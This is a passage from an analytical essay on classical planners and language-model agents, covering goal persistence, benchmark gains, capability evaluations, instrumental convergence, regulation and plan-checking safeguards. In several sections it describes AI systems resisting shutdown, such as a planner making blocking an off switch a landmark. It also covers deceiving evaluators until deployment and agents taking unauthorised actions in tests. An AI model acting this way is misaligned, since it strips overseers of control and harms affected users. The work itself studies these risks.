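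Inserting the same output into a half-finished program in another programming language usually made the model do that job there, with different code, so the signal influences what the model does and isn't tied to particular words. The signal lasted while the model wrote the code for the job. But a standard transformer can't carry an internal state forward through a long text, because each transfer to a later token uses up a layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with what it has written so far, and works out what remains. When they changed what the heads read from the instructions while the model was partway through a job, it switched to a different one.

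If agents in general work this way, a goal from the prompt lasts only as long as its text stays in the context or in notes the agent can reread, so people could change the goal by editing the text. However, the evidence comes from one model and short programming tasks. Training can also leave a model with tendencies that aren't described in any prompt, as the useless keys suggest, and deleting text wouldn't remove those.

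### Is the goal only in the observer's description?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well an observer's model fits a system. For example, a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in this maze fits all three descriptions. Different systems can also pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier couldn't tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned.

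This objection is stronger against claims about hidden goals than against the Blocksworld scores. Everitt and colleagues state the goal in the prompt and measure success in centimetres, so they don't have to infer the model's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that separating ability from the use of ability could solve some of the problems they raise. Their experiment also used raw weights, while Sen Sharma and colleagues read the activity of a running model and changed its behaviour by intervening on that activity. But Sen Sharma and colleagues still chose in advance what counted as a goal. The agent that fetched useless keys may have had collecting keys as a goal, followed a habit from games or misjudged the maze, and each explanation predicts different behaviour elsewhere.

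Making and testing such predictions may be enough to estimate risk. An observer can block an agent's way in a safe setting and see whether it keeps going, without first settling what a goal is.

### A planner in numbers

To see when a planner helps, suppose that success requires an agent to understand the situation correctly, find a valid plan, and carry it out. If each probability assumes that the earlier stages went well, the chance of success is

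$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{modelling}) \times P(\text{planning}) \times P(\text{execution})$$

The numbers in this table are invented:

| Agent | Modelling | Planning | Execution | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak planner, unaided | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Same agent with a classical planner | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Strong planner, unaided | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The classical planner almost never fails to find a plan, but to use it the agent has to translate its situation into PDDL, and it makes more mistakes in translating the situation than in understanding it informally. The weak agent's success rate still doubles. The strong agent's success rate would fall from 0.77 to 0.71 if it used the planner and translated no better than the weak agent.

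With these numbers, a planner helps any agent whose own planning works less than about 83% of the time. The strong agent would benefit only if it translated correctly more than about 86% of the time. A strong agent may well translate that accurately in practice, because models that plan well often translate well too. An agent could also do better by using the planner only for problems it finds hard.

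A planner can help an agent only on the tasks where the agent calls it. If the weak agent called the planner on half its tasks, chosen at random, its success rate would be about 0.53.

### Measured gains and losses

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares models that write plans themselves with the same models in a system that translates the task into PDDL files, repairs them in up to four rounds, and calls a planner. The table shows results from the study's May 2026 version.

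| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Arranging meetings | 85% | 81% | 84% | 84% |

The planner system greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on the first four tasks but didn't change those of Gemini 3 Flash, which had little room to improve. In Sokoban puzzles with very long corridors, it raised GPT-5's success rate from 34% to 40% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. A planner can therefore hinder a model that does a task well unaided, as in the invented example, and the loss can be much larger than six points.

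The gains for GPT-5.4 are probably overstated. Without the planner, it did worse on Mystery Blocksworld than o1-preview did in 2024, so its settings or prompt may have lowered its score. Another language model graded the answers against reference solutions, and its scores for the same answers varied by up to 12 percentage points. The repair rounds also gave the planner system extra attempts.

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) isolated the planner's contribution better. Its agent answers requests by calling software tools, such as a weather service that needs coordinates from a separate city lookup. A program describes the tools in PDDL for a classical planner, treating each tool's required inputs as preconditions and its outputs as effects. The PDDL records only that some coordinates are available, not which city they belong to, and a language model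 fills in the details during execution. In one version, the researchers replaced the classical planner with a language model and left everything else the same.

The versions with and without the classical planner used the same PDDL, so translation errors couldn't cancel out the planner's advantage. With the open models gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B, the version with the planner did better on every measure, by 4.4 to 16.8 percentage points. With GPT-5 mini, the strongest of the three models, the difference ranged from −0.1 to 4.8 points. The whole system with GPT-5 mini still beat an ordinary tool-using agent with the same model by 5 to 14 points, so most of that gain came from parts other than the planner, such as the checks on each call.

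The planner's search mattered most where one action could undo the conditions for another, such as turning off the mobile connection before sending a message. On those tasks, the full system scored 98% with gpt-oss-20b, and a simpler planner that ignored delete effects (the conditions an action undoes) scored 9 points lower. An ordinary agent scored 63%. Explaining in its prompt how the tools depended on each other raised that to 80%, so knowing the rules accounted for only part of the full system's gain.

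*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent with a planner succeeded at security tasks over 20% more often than a leading agent without one. On tasks that both completed, the agent with the planner took less than half the time and money. The system also gave that agent a set of ready-made actions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the planner alone.

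### Capability tests that forbid tools

A test that forbids tools may underestimate what an agent could do outside the test. An agent that can run commands might install a classical planner, or a user might connect one to it.

How much a tool-free test underestimates an agent depends on what limits the agent. GPT-5.4 solved 7% of the disguised Logistics tasks alone and all of them with the planner system. Even if poor settings explain part of this gap, someone who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated the combined system. For Gemini 3 Flash, the tool-free score was about right. A planner adds little when the hard part is finding information or judging what people want. Tool-free tests should therefore underestimate planning less as models get better at it, though perhaps not for tasks as hard as Sokoban.

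No published study seems to have measured this effect across the tests that developers use for safety decisions. Evaluators could measure it by running each planning test in three ways: with the model alone, with a planner and PDDL that the model must write itself, and with a planner and correct PDDL files. The third test shows what the agent could do if a person or a better model handled the translation. In the invented example, the agent would succeed 89% of the time with correct files.

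Evaluators should also check whether an agent uses a planner without being told to. If they supply a planner with instructions, they could overestimate what the agent does by itself, although this is a fair test of what a determined user could achieve with the agent. METR's time horizons avoid some of this problem because the agents it tests can run code, so the results include any search programs the agents wrote without being told to.

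### When every goal needs the same key

A planner also gives a precise meaning to an old idea about AI risk. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed this into the idea of instrumental convergence. An instrumental subgoal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Everitt and colleagues call such subgoals a key ingredient of many accounts of how AI could cause harm.

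A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that achieves a goal, which makes it the strictest kind of instrumental subgoal. Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a key on the floor and a locked door to a storeroom. One person asks it to fetch medicine from the storeroom, another to read a meter there, and a third to water the plants there. The robot can open the door only by unlocking it with the key, so having the key is a landmark for all three tasks. A planner will have the robot get the key in each case, although nobody gave the robot a built-in drive to acquire keys.

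Small changes to the task show how much this depends on the situation:

| Change | Is having this key still a landmark? |
|---|---|
| The goal is to sweep the corridor | No |
| There is a spare key | No, but having one of the two keys is |
| The storeroom has an open window the robot can use | No |
| The robot already has the key | Yes, but it doesn't need to do anything to get it |

Omohundro and Bostrom make a broader claim than this. Their argument covers anything that makes success easier or more likely across many goals, while a landmark has to appear in every plan for a task. Money, for example, is useful for many goals but isn't a landmark of a task that an agent can complete without spending any. Landmarks are easier to verify, but they leave out much of what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind.

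A planner also has no reason to keep the key once it has reached the goal, so if it plans for a single delivery, it may leave the key in the door. But if it must deliver every day and the door locks itself each time, the most efficient plan may be to keep the key. An ongoing goal can therefore lead a planner to hold on to something it would otherwise use only briefly.

One reply to Omohundro and Bostrom is that a planner considers only what its model contains. The PDDL file for a delivery robot usually doesn't include an off switch, so no plan can include disabling it. Similarly, if a tool in Shrestha and colleagues' system has an undeclared effect, the planner can't use that effect.

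The reply is convincing when a person writes the file and nobody else changes it, but much weaker when a language model writes it. Suppose a guard keeps switching the robot off before it reaches the storeroom. A model trying to repair its failed plan might add the guard and the switch to the file, along with an action that blocks access to the switch. If no delivery could succeed with the switch accessible, blocking it would become a landmark, and the planner would treat it just like the key. This could happen even if the language model had no desire to control people, as long as it described the obstacle accurately and included the blocking action among the options.

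### Proposals to restrict long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose that governments regulate what they call long-term planning agents, meaning algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to better serve a given goal over a long period. They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and resist control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this if the agents are capable enough. They would ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

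Michael Cohen explained the reasoning in an interview with the Center for AI Policy in September 2024. An agent that is very good at maximising its reward will try to remove threats to that reward, including people who might switch it off. An agent that can tell it is being tested can behave well until it is deployed. Cohen said that a law could use training computation as a rough indicator of capability, exempt systems that only imitate people, and relax the restrictions if researchers learn how to build such agents safely.

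Cohen also told the Center for AI Policy that some systems that fit the definition would be harmless or even wonderful, and that the rules would inevitably stop some safe ones. The definition is broad. LAMA is designed to make plans and to prefer those with lower action costs, and some of its plans are very long. Only the condition that an agent be "sufficiently capable" clearly excludes it, so the law's reach would depend heavily on how regulators measure capability.

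Training computation is a poor measure of what a planner adds. A classical planner needs no training, so connecting one to a language model doesn't change the training total, even if the combined system succeeds twice as often. Osogami (2025) raises a similar objection in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*. Osogami shares the concern about long-term planning agents but points out that much of their ability comes from computation they do while running, including search by outside planners.

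Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Regulators would raise the limit one step at a time, once experience showed that shorter sequences carried very little risk. This rule would apply however the agent plans, and regulators wouldn't need to inspect its internal states or know everything about its surroundings.

But the number of actions is only loosely related to harm. An agent can delete a database with one command. More than a thousand moves by an elevator can be harmless. Osogami assumes that developers will have removed actions that are harmful by themselves, but this is difficult to do when an agent can run arbitrary code. Such an agent could also write a thousand-step plan as a program and run it with one command, and regulators would have to decide whether that counts as one action or a thousand.

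## Safety checks that an explicit plan makes possible

If an agent writes its plan in a formal language such as PDDL, people can use a program to check the plan before the agent acts. They can read the goal, simulate the plan using the written rules, and list every fact it changes. They can also remove a step to see whether some harm would still happen, or work out what other people could still do afterwards. These checks cover much more than Osogami's rule, which would have regulators count an agent's actions without asking what they do.

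A goal or plan that exists only as activity inside a network is much harder to inspect, as the experiments with probes showed. A chain of thought is easier to read, but a program can't execute ordinary prose, and the text may leave out steps.

### Plans that leave room for others

A side effect is any change a plan makes that isn't part of the goal. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot truck that has to cross a grid to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route gets the truck to the factory but cuts the animals off from all three places.

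The truck can also clean up to three cells. If the planner has to preserve as many of the animals' goals as possible, the truck cleans some cells along the way. The beaver can then reach the tree, and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a different route, leaving only the wood out of reach.

An ordinary planner can find this plan if we change the task slightly. Once the truck reaches the factory, an added action records the current state. The planner then takes each animal's goal in turn, starting from the recorded state each time. It either finds actions that take the animal to its goal or gives up on that goal. Giving up adds a penalty of 1, while those actions and the truck's own moves add none, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one that blocks the fewest goals.

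The ordinary plan for this problem took half a second to find, had 17 side effects and blocked three goals. A plan with the fewest possible side effects had 13 but still blocked all three goals, because minimizing the number of side effects ignores which ones matter to anyone. The goal-preserving plan took 38 seconds to find and blocked one goal. In the other 11 test problems, goal-preserving plans blocked no goals, though ordinary plans blocked goals in only four of them.

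This kind of condition could also stop the delivery robot in the previous section from keeping the storeroom key. If a nurse may need to enter the storeroom, a plan that returns the key to its place scores better than one in which the robot keeps it. But someone has to list the nurse's goal first. The method also considers only what others can do immediately after the plan ends and ignores what they are doing while it runs. Klassen and colleagues warn that someone could reverse the technique to find plans that deliberately restrict other people.

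### Forbidden states and moral rules

A simpler safeguard is a rule that some situation must never occur. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) studies tasks in which a given condition must stay false throughout the plan. For the vaccine delivery described earlier, the condition could be "the vaccine is in the van and the cooler is off". If the loading action lacks its cooler precondition, as before, the faulty four-action plan breaks this rule at its first step, so the planner has to switch on the cooler before loading the vaccine. The rule catches the mistake because someone stated the requirement separately from the loading action. It wouldn't help if the file wrongly listed the cooler as on at the start.

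Rules can also concern how a plan achieves its goal. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) turns principles from moral philosophy into tests that a program can run. It uses two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can pull a lever to send the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. The task description gives each fact and action a moral value, such as −5 for the five deaths and −1 for pushing someone.

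| Principle | A plan passes if | Pull the lever | Push the man | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | no action is bad in itself | Pass | Fail | polynomial |
| Do no harm | leaving out actions wouldn't prevent any harm in the outcome | Fail | Fail | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | the goal doesn't depend on any harm in the outcome | Pass | Fail | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes the first and third tests, aims at something good and nothing bad, and does more good than harm | Pass | Fail | co-NP-complete |
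| Utilitarianism | no reachable outcome is better | Pass | Pass | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | no other plan would avoid any harm in the outcome | Fail | Fail | PSPACE-complete |

The program tests whether harm is a means to the goal by deleting the harmful effect and running the plan again. If the one person on the side track survives, the five are still safe, so the person's death was only a side effect. If the man on the bridge never lands on the track, the trolley kills the five, so the plan depended on his death.

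A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. For the do-no-harm test, the proof is a list of actions whose removal would have prevented some harm. Finding the list can be slow because it may require testing the removal of several actions together. For example, if a plan turns on a lamp and lights a candle, the room stays bright unless both actions are removed. A plan with 20 actions has about a million possible combinations to remove. Checking the last two principles in the table requires comparing the plan with everything else the agent could have done, which is as hard as planning itself.

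These are worst-case results, and short plans may be easy to check. Still, the results imply that a supervisor can enforce "never do this" with little computation, while confirming that no less harmful plan existed may take a great deal. The verdicts also depend on the values someone entered. Pushing fails the deontological test because Lindner and colleagues marked it as bad. Their tests count only harm that remains at the end, so injuring someone and then treating the injury can pass the do-no-harm test unless the task description includes a permanent record of the injury.

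### Inferring a goal from actions

Sometimes an observer can see what an agent does but not its goal or plan. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, infer the goal by running a planner twice for each possibility. One run finds the cheapest plan that reaches goal $G$ and includes the observed actions $O$ in order. The other finds the cheapest plan for $G$ that doesn't. The difference between their costs is

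$$\Delta = c(G, O) - c(G, \text{not } O)$$

If the observed actions are a detour on the way to $G$, $\Delta$ is large and $G$ is a poor explanation. The method turns this into a probability:

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta}}$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive number that represents how strongly the agent prefers lower-cost plans. Multiplying by each goal's initial probability, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives each goal's updated probability.

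In one example, someone walks across a grid towards one of six places, A to F. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs $\sqrt{2}$. After six steps, the lowest-cost route to A costs $7 + 3\sqrt{2} \approx 11.24$ if it includes the observed steps and $1 + 5\sqrt{2} \approx 8.07$ if it doesn't, so $\Delta$ is 3.17. For C, $\Delta$ is only 0.83. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a probability of about 4% for A and 30% for C. If A and C seemed equally likely at the start, C is now about seven and a half times as likely as A. The walker is going to E, which is clearly the most likely destination after 11 steps. An earlier version of the method would have ruled out all six places, because the walker wasn't taking a shortest route to any of them.

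The researchers also tested the method on a simulated hacker with 15 possible goals, such as stealing data from particular servers. When the observer saw half of the hacker's actions, the method identified the right goal in all 15 test problems. LAMA took less than five seconds per problem, even though it had to plan for every possible goal.

Poor planning can make the estimates wrong. In a Blocksworld test where the blocks spell one of 20 words, the planner LAMA failed to identify the right word in 27% of problems when it stopped at the first plan it found, even when given every action. With four minutes per problem, it always ranked the right word first or tied for first.

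The method needs a list of possible goals, a known starting state and actions with predictable effects. It also assumes that the agent usually prefers efficient plans. The simulated hacker followed an optimal plan, but a real one might take detours to mislead an observer.

### Checks on language-model agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), the closest test of side effects in language-model agents, gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program checked the record of each run for task success and unauthorised actions. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the others. Models that completed about the same share of tasks differed by a factor of 4.7 in how often they took unauthorised actions, so a success score is a poor guide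 to side effects. The program could make these checks because the designers knew which actions each task authorised, and it made them only after the agent had acted.

Other systems check each action before it happens. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, which gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A widely used standard for connecting agents to tools lets providers label their tools "read-only" or "destructive", but these labels are only advisory, so a safety check can't rely on them alone. Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. For example, each of the truck's moves might be acceptable by itself, even though together they cut off the beaver.

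Recent work on goal recognition mostly uses language models as the observer. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with a method that counts how many of each goal's landmarks the observed actions have achieved. The table shows how often the right goal was among the top-ranked goals in four planning domains. The fourth model, the small Qwen 3.5-9B, did far worse.

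| Share of actions observed | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

GPT-OSS-20B's lead at 10% is partly due to ties, since it put almost five goals in joint first place on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. GPT-4o hardly benefited from more evidence, which suggests that it mostly guessed which goals were plausible. The models had to give scores before any explanation, which may have hurt those that did little reasoning before answering. Even so, the results give little reason to replace the landmark method when a PDDL description is available. The observed actions came from plans for standard domains, so the study doesn't show how well either approach would detect the goals of a language-model agent at work.

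### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes much more general checks for AI systems, using three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or puts a limit on the chance that it doesn't. In the vaccine example, the PDDL file, the cooler rule and a validator are simple versions of these parts. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its output.

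The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A system proved safe for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least $(1 - \epsilon)^n$. This bound shrinks as the number of steps grows, as does a language model's chance of finishing a long puzzle without an error. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is about 37%. Finding a trustworthy value for $\epsilon$ may be harder than writing the proof.

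Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) explains that timely international agreement became less likely and that AI progressed faster than expected. The programme cancelled its plan to train specialised AI systems, moved £18 million to verification tools, and chose cybersecurity as its first focus. Dalrymple's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) suggests a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a first demonstration.

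Software is a sensible place to start because programs already have precise rules. AI is also making proofs much easier to produce, as GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs of planning strategies showed. But people still have to decide what to prove, and Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions that humans must audit.

### Missing effects and imperfect rules

None of these methods can check an effect that the model leaves out. If the model has no fact for a broken vase, a plan that breaks the vase looks harmless. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) calls incomplete models inevitable, and the frame and qualification problems help explain why.

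Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a written model at least makes visible. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI can carry out a harmful plan with an accurate model of just one route to its goal, but a safety guarantee has to cover every effect that matters. The AI's own model may also exist only in weights that nobody can read. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can analyse formally, but this is still largely a research goal. Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions wouldn't be enough either,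 because errors can also enter through observations, memory or the execution of actions.

Good specifications are also hard to write. Nobody has a formal definition of "harm" that covers everything a chatbot might say. A simpler measure may work in ordinary cases but fail once a planner searches for the best plan that satisfies it, and better planners are more likely to find the measure's gaps. The truck's score, for example, depends only on whether an animal can still reach its goal, so a plan that made the raccoon's journey ten times longer would still get a perfect score.

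Dalrymple and colleagues point out that useful specifications can be narrow, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser provably can't make certain pathogens. AI systems could also suggest specifications and find cases where two specifications conflict. This approach is convincing for machines with a limited job, but much less so for a general assistant.

### Agents that keep their plans to themselves

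An agent that plans well internally doesn't need to write a PDDL file, and using a planner may hinder it, as sometimes happened with Gemini 3 Flash. As models improve, explicit plans may become rare unless someone requires them for safety. An agent may also submit a plan that reveals nothing about its real purpose.

A gatekeeper, a separate program that carries out only plans that have passed the checks, can enforce the rules even if that purpose stays hidden. If the model correctly describes every permitted action, the agent can't cause an effect that the rules forbid, provided it has no other way to act. In Anthropic's security tests, the Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet connection, but they did have one.

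Safety checks on explicit plans are most reliable for systems such as warehouse robots, laboratory machines and agents with a few well-documented tools, provided that every revised plan is checked again. Goal recognition can still help when an agent reveals no plan, as long as observers can log its actions and list the goals that worry them. For an agent with a command line and open internet access, a rule can block particular commands, such as one that deletes a backup, but it can't guarantee much about what the permitted programs will do.
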